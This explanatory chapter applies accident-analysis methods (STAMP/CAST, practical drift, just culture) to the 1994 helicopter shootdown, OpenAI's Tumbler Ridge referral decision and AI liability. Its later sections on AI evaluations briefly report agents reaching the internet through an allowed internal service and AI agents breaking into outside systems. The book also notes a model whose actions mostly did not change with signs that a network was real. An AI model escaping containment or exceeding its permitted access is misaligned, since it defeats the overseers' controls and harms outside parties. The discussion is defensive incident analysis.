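A map of shared parts can show how two exceptions combined to do harm, but not why the people in charge let them combine. Perrow's theory is less useful here because it starts from failures. In Nancy Leveson's model, accidents come from inadequate control of behaviour and can happen when no part breaks. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) applies this model to the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US Air Force fighters. The helicopters had several approved exceptions that the fighter pilots didn't know about.

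### Accidents as a control problem

Leveson calls the model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It has four main terms:

- A *safety constraint* is a limit that the system's behaviour must stay within. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value.
- A *control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints, each giving orders to the level below.
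- *Feedback* is the information that comes back up, such as a sensor reading or an audit.
- A *process model* is a controller's picture of the system it controls. For a person, this is a set of beliefs. For software, it may be a few stored variables.

A controller acts on its process model, meaning its model of the system it controls, so it can follow its instructions exactly and still do harm if that model is wrong. The model may be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, late or misread, as when Ariane 5's main computer interpreted diagnostic data as flight data.

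Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system was designed to keep liquid out of the flare, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded, although no physical control had failed before that.

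Everyone at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

### The steps of CAST

CAST is the method for applying this model to an accident. *Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025) lists its steps in the same order as Leveson's 2019 handbook.

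| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the system and the boundary of the analysis | A list of who and what is in scope |
| 2. Describe the loss and the hazard (the dangerous state that led to it) | A statement of what the controls had to prevent |
| 3. Derive safety constraints from the hazard | A list of limits on the system's behaviour |
| 4. Describe the events without conclusions or blame | A timeline, with questions about why each event happened |
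| 5. Analyse the physical equipment | Failures, unsafe interactions and missing protections |
| 6. Model the existing control structure | A diagram of controllers, orders and feedback |
| 7. Examine each controller, starting at the bottom | Its part in the loss, and why its actions seemed right at the time |
| 8. Look for flaws across the whole structure | Problems that no single controller could see, such as poor coordination |
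| 9. Recommend changes | Better controls and, where useful, a programme for improving them over time |

The logs and interviews from comparing planned and actual work supply much of the material for steps 4 and 7. Any exception is worth adding to the diagram in step 6, along with the constraint it relaxes and everyone who needed to know about it.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, American, Turkish, British and French aircraft patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 fighters entered the zone to check it for Iraqi aircraft. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, was watching the area.

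The hazard was that someone would mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat and shoot at it. Leveson derives constraints for each level of command. The fighter pilots had to know which friendly aircraft were in the zone and had to follow the rules of engagement, which set the conditions for opening fire. The AWACS crew had to track every aircraft and warn the fighters if they targeted a friendly one.

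The equipment worked as intended, except possibly the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft by a coded reply. The lead pilot queried the helicopters several times but got a friendly reply for only about a second, which nobody has fully explained. The crews also couldn't talk to each other, because the F-15s normally used jam-resistant radios incompatible with those on the helicopters.

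### Which rules did not apply to the helicopters

| Ordinary rule | Exception for the Army helicopters | Who lacked the information |
|---|---|---|
| No aircraft enters the no-fly zone until fighters have searched it | They could enter first, because they flew so often to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq | The F-15 pilots |
| Aircraft fly in the zone only with AWACS coverage | They could fly without it inside the *security zone*, a smaller area within the no-fly zone | The F-15 pilots and the AWACS crew |
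| Aircraft in the zone use the zone's radio frequency | They stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way there, because they lacked the newer radios | The staff who wrote the F-15 pilots' radio procedures |

The commander of the operation testified that staff had presented the radio exception to him as a safety measure. Leveson found this reason in only one account of the shootdown, a book by Joan Piper, a victim's mother who had attended the hearings. The official accident report omits it, which makes it seem that the helicopter crews simply forgot to change frequency.

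The second exception did not cover the fatal flight, which was going beyond the security zone to the town of Irbil. The night before, the Army commander at Zakhu had asked to fly it without AWACS coverage, and headquarters had refused. The helicopter crews therefore reported to the AWACS by radio, gave their destination and believed they were under its control.

The crews also used the wrong identification code, and no exception covered this. They followed the orders they had, but for at least two years the Army's copy of the daily flight orders had omitted an instruction to change codes on entering the zone. The error may not have mattered, since an Air Force task force concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply whatever code the crews used.

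### What each controller believed

| Controller | Belief | Reality | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | They were the first friendly aircraft in the zone | The helicopters had entered about an hour earlier | Helicopter flight times, or a warning from the AWACS |
| Helicopter pilots | The AWACS crew was following their route | The controller they spoke to didn't know what the code name for their destination meant | Any sign that the controller hadn't understood |
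| AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | They were deep inside it | Steady radar contact, which the mountains interrupted |
| Senior officer on the AWACS, who enforced the rules of engagement | The helicopters had landed, and the fighter pilots would consult him before firing | The helicopters were in the air, and the pilots didn't consult him | A report from the AWACS crew and a request from the pilots |
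| Commander of the operation | AWACS crews tracked Army helicopters, and every squadron knew their flight times | Neither was true | Reports on what AWACS crews and F-15 squadrons actually did |

The F-15 pilots had good reasons for their belief. Their flight schedule listed them as the first mission of the day and left out the helicopters. The daily orders mentioned the helicopters but gave their times only as "as required". The lead pilot checked twice by radio for changes and heard of none, although the helicopters had already reported to the AWACS three times. When he reported an unknown radar contact, the AWACS controller first said nothing was there, and later said something was there but didn't identify it as friendly.

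The lead pilot then flew past at over 500 mph (800 km/h) for a visual check and, by his account, got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. The helicopters carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds. The training photographs showed Black Hawks only from the ground and without these tanks. Other pilots who repeated the manoeuvre for investigators couldn't identify the helicopters or see the American flags painted on them.

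The operation's commander drew the wrong conclusion from his own experience. He had flown on the helicopters dozens of times and heard the pilots report their positions, and he saw no sign that AWACS crews were ignoring them. He also attended briefings for F-16 pilots that included the helicopters' flight times. But the F-16 squadrons had those times only because their staff went and collected them. They did so because F-16s often flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15 squadron across the street didn't collect them. An executive who has seen an exception work well may likewise have been watching an unusually careful team.

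### Why the information did not reach the pilots

The commander had personally approved the flight on 13 April, and the destinations reached the joint operations centre that evening. But the centre had no procedure for passing such details to the staff who scheduled the fighters. The operation once had an officer who coordinated the Army and the Air Force, but that post disappeared when the mission changed in 1991, and nobody took over the job. Leveson calls this *asynchronous evolution*, meaning that one part of a control structure changes without matching changes in the others.

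According to Piper, Army pilots complained six months before the shootdown that fighters were locking their radar onto the helicopters too often, and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Army pilots got new radios only after the accident.

This was a mixed case. Leveson concludes that the lead pilot broke the rules of engagement, because he didn't report to the senior officer on the AWACS or establish that the helicopters were hostile. The rules are secret, so outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. But the helicopters were slow and posed no threat to the F-15s, and the encounter lasted seven minutes, so he had time to ask.

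William Perry, then US Secretary of Defense, listed four causes: the pilots' misidentification, the AWACS crew's failure to intervene, the poor integration of helicopters into the operation and the failure of the identification system. Leveson argues that reducing the accident to these causes inhibits learning. That is a little harsh, since the third cause is close to Leveson's own conclusion. But the third cause doesn't explain how the helicopters came to operate separately, which an organisation would need to know to prevent the same problem elsewhere.

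The military narrowed the exceptions afterwards. Without AWACS coverage, helicopters could make only administrative flights as far as Zakhu, and only if the daily orders listed them. AWACS controllers also had to periodically broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters.

### Snook's practical drift

In his book *Friendly Fire*, Army lieutenant colonel Scott Snook instead attributes the same accident to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

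The clearest example is the handover between AWACS controllers. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over to a colleague when they entered it. But the helicopters usually flew only a few miles in, so two handovers in quick succession seemed wasteful, and the crews stopped making them. This was harmless until a flight went much deeper into the zone, and the controller responsible for it had never spoken to the helicopter pilots.

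Normalization of deviance involves a known departure from a standard, whereas in practical drift a new crew may learn the local habit as the normal way to work and never notice that it departs from the standard.

Leveson also describes a gradual shift towards more efficient and less safe habits, but puts more weight on the commanders who gave no guidance on helicopters and didn't check what the crews were doing. Leveson rejects two of Snook's more specific explanations, and seems right to do so. Snook suggests that a broken console contributed to the missing handover by forcing one controller to sit away from the other, but the controllers didn't hand helicopters over even when they sat side by side. Snook also points out that the crew had never trained together, but experienced instructors were just as confused about who was tracking the helicopters.

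Practical drift explains the missing handover well, but not the exceptions, which people in authority had approved. The exceptions may also have encouraged the drift by making the helicopters look like someone else's job. One controller testified that an instructor had told the crew, "They're there, but don't pay any attention to them." On 14 April the crew still treated the helicopters this way, although the flight needed AWACS coverage. Investigators should therefore look for habits that began with an exception and spread to cases it doesn't cover.

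### A control structure for an AI test

This example is invented but resembles Anthropic's cyber evaluations with its partner Irregular. A company approves a test of a model with its filters off because an outside partner will run the test in an isolated environment.

| Level | What it controls | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Whether the test may run without filters | Evidence that the environment is isolated |
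| Evaluation team | The task, the prompt and the start of each run | The partner's network settings and alerts from monitoring |
| Outside partner | The test environment and its network | Confirmation that it has understood the company's requirements |
| Monitoring staff | Whether a run continues | Live logs and a list of the targets the model may attack |
| Model | The tools it uses | The results of its actions |

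Suppose the partner misunderstands the plan and leaves the internet connection on. The approver has the *wrong belief* that the environment is offline. Nothing corrects this belief, because the plan describes an offline test and the evaluation team reports only the model's scores.

The *missing constraint* is that a run without filters may not start until someone has tried and failed to reach the internet from the test machine. With this constraint, the team would have discovered the open connection before the first run.

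In such a structure, people control an AI agent and the agent controls its tools. An accurate picture of its surroundings may not be enough to make the agent behave well, although Leveson's model might suggest it would be. In Anthropic's experiments, clearer signs that a network was real mostly didn't change what Claude Mythos 5 did. It's safer to enforce the constraint outside the AI model than to rely on correcting its beliefs.

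### Fault trees and five whys

To build a fault tree, engineers start with a loss and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. They can then calculate the probability of the loss. Leveson objects that such methods concentrate on failures and miss harmful interactions between working parts. At Moerdijk, for example, an engineer looking for a protection system that had failed to close would not have found one.

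A careful analyst could add "the system closes while gas is building up" to the fault tree, but only after thinking of it. CAST is more likely to lead an investigator to that possibility. But CAST doesn't produce probabilities, so a fault tree is more useful for comparing how much two fixes would reduce a known risk.

In the "five whys" method, an investigator asks why the harm happened, then asks why about each answer, usually about five times. The method is quick but follows a single chain of causes. For the shootdown, one investigator might say that the pilot fired because he mistook the helicopters for Hinds, and recommend better training photographs. Another might say that he fired because he thought no friendly aircraft were there, and end with the exception that let the helicopters enter first. Both chains are accurate, but following one would not lead an investigator to the other.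 Leveson avoids this problem by rejecting the idea of a single root cause.

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists CAST as one of four widely used methods that examine the whole organisation, along with AcciMap, HFACS and FRAM.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework specifically for incidents that involve AI agents. They sort causes into three groups:

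- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, an unreliable tool or a web page with malicious text.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

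The framework's main advantage over CAST is that it specifies the evidence investigators need to test each explanation. Developers should keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, along with a log of changes to the system and details of each tool. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Investigators who start late may find the records gone, so they should first ask the company to preserve them.

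Ezell and colleagues draw on HFACS, an aviation method whose top level covers organisational influences, but their taxonomy has no category for an organisation's approvals. Investigators would probably record a switched-off filter as a scaffolding problem, but the closest entries, scaffolding that "does not function as intended" or "functions ineffectively", don't fit a filter that someone switched off with permission. The framework is therefore best used to analyse the model's part in an incident, alongside CAST for the people and organisations overseeing it.

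### What the Software Engineering Institute found

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) is a study of 100 harmful events and near misses from the public AI Incident Database. Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sorted these into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property, often because a moving machine didn't keep a safe distance. Other common losses were of freedom, income or benefits. None of the losses or hazards was unique to AI, which suggests that methods from older industries can be useful.

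Walsh and Schulker applied CAST to an incident involving a health-care model that used patients' costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients in a special care programme if the model scored them above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to doctors for evaluation.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted the wrong quantity | They couldn't see how the model worked and got no feedback on its results |
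| Engineers | Chose cost as a measure of need | They knew little about the medical and social context and lacked a better measure |
| Doctors | Didn't enrol some patients with complex needs | They trusted the model and had similar biases |

The most important flaw was that none of the three groups received information on how well the model worked in use. Walsh and Schulker recommend having the model predict a more direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results. They warn that a human reviewer doesn't eliminate the risk, because a doctor with the same bias would approve the same decisions.

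The example shows that investigators can use CAST on an AI system that did what its developers asked for. It doesn't show that CAST works better than other methods, because Walsh and Schulker didn't compare it with any. They also cite no interviews to support explanations such as "trusted the model", and an investigator with access to the hospitals would want to check those explanations.

### Cost, data needs and agreement

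Most of the evidence on staff and time is about STPA, a related method that engineers use to find hazards before an accident. Leveson reports a comparison of STPA with HAZOP, an older method in which a team works through possible deviations such as a blocked flow, at a fertilizer plant. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. Neither team knew about an earlier accident at the plant, but the STPA team found the flaw behind it and the HAZOP team didn't. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one plant, and finding hazards is a different task from investigating an accident.

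Fowler and colleagues call drawing CAST diagrams "a tedious task" and tried to speed it up with ChatGPT 3.5, testing it on a well-documented 1990 British Airways accident. They accepted its list of safety constraints unchanged but had to correct its control structure, which at one point put air traffic control under the flight crew. That model is now very old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. A harder test would be a new accident, where the model couldn't draw on a published explanation.

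CAST also needs a lot of information, especially about senior people. For the shootdown, Leveson had a 21-volume official report, a government audit and two books, but still couldn't see the rules of engagement. Much of the testimony came from people who faced prosecution, and some of them changed their stories. At Moerdijk, the official report didn't explain some of management's decisions, so Leveson could only guess at the reasons. A company investigating itself could ask its managers directly, though they might not be willing to answer.

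It's unclear how often two analysts using CAST would reach the same findings. Leveson says that researchers still need to study how well analysts with training perform these analyses, and that inexperienced STPA teams have weakened many published comparisons. The results therefore probably depend heavily on the analyst's skill. As a simple precaution, two people could draw the control structure separately and compare their diagrams before either begins to explain the accident.

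A related problem is that CAST will nearly always find flaws. Leveson expects every level of an organisation to contribute to the harm, and the investigation of the shootdown identified 130 factors. As with OpenAI's test runs, a comparison with routine flights helps to show which factors to fix first. Many safe flights had used the exception for entering the zone early, whereas the trip to Irbil took the helicopters well beyond where AWACS crews expected them.

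## Assigning responsibility when nobody broke a rule

When a CAST analysis is finished, the people who were hurt will still ask who is responsible. That question can mean four different things, and each meaning had a different answer in the Uber crash in Tempe.

| Question | Kind of question | Answer in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Fact | The operator, who wasn't watching the road, and Uber, through its design and oversight |
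| Who could have prevented it? | Fact, about what else could have happened | The operator, or anyone at Uber who could have kept Volvo's brakes on or the second operator in the car |
| Who should be blamed? | Moral judgement, discipline or criminal law | Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber; the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 |
| Who should pay? | Civil law and policy | Uber, which settled with relatives of Elaine Herzberg within weeks |

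Someone who could have prevented a harm may not deserve blame for it, because they may have had no reason to expect it. Investigators often miss this distinction. Who should pay is a separate question, since an employer often has to pay for its staff's mistakes even if it did nothing wrong.

### Why safety investigators leave out blame and payment

Under international rules, air accident investigations aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. US law also bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports.

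The main reason to keep blame separate from the investigation is that witnesses who fear prosecution may change their stories, as some did after the 1994 helicopter shootdown. Investigators also tend to stop looking for causes once they have someone to blame.

Victims bear much of the burden, because they may have to pay lawyers and experts to establish facts that the investigators already know. A report that lists 130 contributing factors can also read as if nobody did anything wrong. The public may never learn whether the person who made a poor decision is still making such decisions.

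Aviation makes up for some of this. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay proven damages of up to about $200,000 for a passenger's death on an international flight, whether or not it was at fault. AI has no equivalent, and usually no independent investigator either. The NTSB gains nothing by declining to assign blame, but a company that writes a blame-free postmortem about itself may be protecting itself from a lawsuit. It seems best to keep blame and compensation out of the causal analysis, but to state in writing who will handle them and what evidence those people will receive.

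### Just culture and the careful approver

*Just culture* is an approach to discipline that bases the response on the kind of conduct, not on how much harm followed. The safety researcher James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, gave it the three categories that many hospitals and airlines use.

| Conduct | Usual response | Example for an approver |
|---|---|---|
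| *Human error*: an unintended slip or lapse | Console the person and fix the system | Signs an old draft of a waiver by mistake |
| *At-risk behaviour*: a choice whose risk the person doesn't see, or wrongly thinks justified | Coach the person and remove the incentives | Renews a waiver without reading the file, because earlier renewals went well |
| *Recklessness*: conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Renews a waiver after learning that the compensating safeguard doesn't work |

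Suppose a manager reads the full analysis, tests the compensating safeguard, sets an expiry date for the exception and accepts a small risk for a good reason, but the harm happens anyway. Under just culture, the approval wasn't a slip, because the manager meant to give it. It was neither at-risk behaviour nor recklessness, because the evidence justified the risk. The manager should therefore face no penalty, even if the harm was terrible.

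In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that it had turned out badly. To guard against this bias after a disaster, investigators can have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge the approval file.

Reason also recommended a *substitution test*, in which investigators consider whether a comparable colleague with the same information would have done the same. This works well for judging one person, but badly for judging an organisation or an industry, because everyone in it may have the same bad habit.

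An approver can also change category over time. Someone who signed carefully in January but renewed in June without looking at new warnings is no longer a careful approver. Dekker makes a more basic objection, that the line between the categories depends on who draws it. If the managers who granted an exception also decide whether its use was reckless, they may call someone more junior reckless.

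### The nearest human and the impersonal rule

Madeleine Elish, who studies technology and society, uses the term *moral crumple zone* (2019) for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person similarly protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on operators who had worked from misleading instruments.

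The Tempe operator is a partial example. She had been neglecting her job, but Uber had left her as the only protection, and prosecutors charged only her. When the harm involves an approved exception, the nearest human may instead be the last person who signed a renewal.

Blame can also disappear. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes an *accountability sink*, an arrangement in which a rule determines the decision, so the people affected can't find anyone able to change it. In 1999, for example, staff of the airline KLM at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers and the government had ordered their destruction. KLM had to apologise, even though its staff had followed the procedure.

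To check for both patterns, an investigator can ask what any operator named in a report could actually have changed. If the report cites a rule ("the case did not meet our criteria"), the investigator can ask who wrote the criteria and who could have revised them.

### Whether system explanations excuse everyone

Critics of systems thinking object that blaming an organisation's structure for harm lets everyone in it avoid responsibility. An executive can adopt the safety researchers' language, express regret about "systemic factors" and continue as before.

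A properly approved exception has a named owner of the remaining risk. In the US government's security framework, a senior "authorizing official" formally accepts the risk left after safeguards. A chief AI officer who waives one of OMB's practices has a similar role. If harm occurs, these officials have to explain why they accepted the risk and see that someone repairs the damage, though owning the risk doesn't make them guilty. Recording their names before any harm is known also makes it harder to pick a scapegoat later.

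This reply works only if the owner had the information and the power to refuse. A junior employee who signs because they can't realistically refuse is another moral crumple zone. The reply also fails when several exceptions combine, as in Tempe, because each owner accepted the risk of one exception and nobody accepted the combined risk. Responsibility then moves up to whoever could grant several exceptions without requiring anyone to review them together. The objection is therefore wrong about well-documented exceptions, though it is often right about others.

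### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

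By that account, OpenAI followed its rule. The threshold worked like a sanctioned exception because it exempted a class of worrying accounts from referral, although strictly it wasn't one, since nobody suspended a rule. The ban and a system for detecting banned users who return were supposed to cover the remaining risk. That system missed a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named the shooter. The case is therefore mixed, even if the June decision was correct under the rule.

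The wording of the rule has changed:

| Date | Published wording |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | If reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may" refer the case |
| April 2026 | If conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, and the user need not have discussed a target, means or timing |

The first wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* and the second from its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Even the first appeared two months after the ban, so an investigator would need the internal text in force in June 2025.

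The requirement that a threat be "imminent" seems to be the weak point. The attack came eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have applied the requirement correctly and still taken the case no further. An imminence test identifies the most urgent threats, which are not necessarily the most serious.

A looser threshold has drawbacks too. When OpenAI first disclosed that it might report users, many people were angry that it was scanning their conversations at all, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts a year and that 10 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict threshold, reviewers send 100 accounts to the police, including 4 of the 10. Under a looser one, they send 1,000, including 7. The looser threshold would lead them to report three more attackers, but it would also expose 897 more harmless people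 to a police inquiry. Someone has to decide whether that is justified, which is a question of values as much as accuracy.

### What the critics allege and what OpenAI changed

Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and their case also concerns the product. One complaint, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), alleges that GPT-4o reinforced violent thoughts and calls the shooting "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September, and British Columbia then sued too.

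The plaintiffs dispute that the June decision was a routine application of the rule. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part. No court has ruled on these claims.

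Kwon's denial doesn't settle what the investigators recommended. A Wall Street Journal report, as summarised by the AI Incident Database, said that staff debated contacting the police but ultimately did not. If someone did overrule the investigators, they might still have followed the rules, because the August wording said only that OpenAI "may" refer a case. But they would have had a specific warning from trained staff, and would need a good reason to count as a careful approver.

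Kwon also said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and define the standards for referrals. If that was true in June 2025, the threshold had an identifiable owner, and an investigator should start by asking Kwon what evidence supported the threshold and who proposed alternatives.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, that the criteria were now more flexible, and that the company would refer the June account if it found it today. The timing suggests the change began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, investigators should ask whether anyone applied them to accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old ones. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention such a review. An organisation that changes a threshold should generally recheck recent borderline cases.

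Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and plans its first report on violence prevention for early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, or the number of referrals that turned out to be justified, outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold is an improvement or is just lower than the old one.

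It is also unknown whether a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy". That claim is reasonable, but to make a stronger one, an investigator would need to know what the police already knew and what they would have done with the information.

Much of the evidence may come out through the courts. OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat records, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). In December a federal judge declined to keep the records entirely sealed. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). Those numbers support OpenAI's defence of the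 model, but if many of the refusals came on the second account, why didn't OpenAI's monitoring trigger another review?

### Following the rules as a legal defence

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Following rules or industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is usually not a complete defence.

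The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, and no law required them to. The appeals court held the owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

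Courts treat government rules in much the same way. A regulation usually sets a minimum, and a jury may find that a reasonable company would have done more. But federal law sometimes overrides state claims, doctors can often rely on professional custom, and federal agencies have some immunity for discretionary decisions, which might cover an AI waiver. A company's own policy carries less weight than any of these because the company wrote it.

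An AI company therefore can't count on the defense that it approved the exception and every laboratory does the same. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. A careful approval file helps, but it also shows a plaintiff which risks the company knew about.

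OpenAI's main argument on Tumbler Ridge is that it has no duty to warn others about a third person, according to Bot Mutiny. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't settle whether it does. US law generally imposes no such duty, but California made an exception for psychotherapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a woman and then killed her. OpenAI had earlier argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real. If the courts find no duty, they may never decide whether the threshold was reasonable.

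If they do find one, the date of the policy change could matter. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs. That rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria between the ban and the shooting, the plaintiffs could probably use that change as evidence.

### The debate over strict liability

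Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm has to pay for it, even if they weren't negligent and didn't intend it. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable if the tiger hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. Kahn links the growing interest in strict liability to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into or interfered with outside systems.

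The case for strict liability is strongest where an exception was approved with care. Suppose a company tests a model with its filters off, and the test has a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $500,000. If a court would consider the precautions reasonable, a negligence rule leaves that cost with the outsiders, and the company has no financial reason to count it. Under strict liability the company bears the cost, so it has a reason to run the test only if the results are worth more than that. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues that the rule would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue.

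Strict liability also separates payment from blame. Victims wouldn't need to prove that the approver was careless, so a company would have less reason to hide the approval file. Criminal penalties would give witnesses more reason to withhold what they know, and safe harbours for reporting might not offset that.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In Canada, British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The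 Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

Kahn lists three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could restrict open-source development, and it might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The worry about open source is serious, because a developer who gives a model away earns little from it and can't control what others do with it. Strict liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay.

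In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports holding AI companies liable but objects to presenting liability as a substitute for regulation. Marcus is right that the two serve different purposes. A lawsuit comes after the harm and needs a plaintiff who knows what happened, whereas a regulator can ask to see an exception while it is still in force.

Under strict liability, the families in a case like Tumbler Ridge would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to show that ChatGPT, or OpenAI's silence about the account, helped cause a crime that someone else chose to commit.

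## Changing the exception and testing the change

Whoever pays for the harm, the organisation still has to decide what to do about the exception. It has six main options, which it can combine.

| Remedy | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the exception | Whatever the exception was for, such as an accurate test | People who still need it find an unofficial way round the rule |
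| Narrow it to fewer people, systems or uses | Time to define the limits, and some usefulness | The harm comes through the part that is still allowed |
| Add an independent compensating safeguard | Money, delay and another part to maintain | It turns out to rely on the same data, network or staff as the safeguard that is off |
| Set an expiry date | Repeated reviews | Renewal becomes automatic, or conditions change before the date |
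| Monitor its use | Staff time and false alarms | Nobody acts on the alert, or they act too late |
| Review all live exceptions together | Weeks of work, often with other projects on hold | The list is incomplete, or reviewers wave entries through |

Narrowing an exception is less safe than it sounds, so a narrow exception needs as much testing as a broad one. OpenAI had already cut its agents off from the internet except for one internal service that fetched software, and the agents reached the internet through that service.

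An expiry date may also come too late. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and a yearly review could easily have fallen after the July incident. An exception like this should expire on a set date or when a new model arrives, whichever comes first. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the partner that built Anthropic's test environment, gives another reason for frequent checks. Irregular had looked for real companies with the same name as the fictional target in one scenario, but missed a little-known website. New websites appear constantly, so even a thorough search goes out of date. Irregular now wants to revalidate its scenarios before each run, although it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations.

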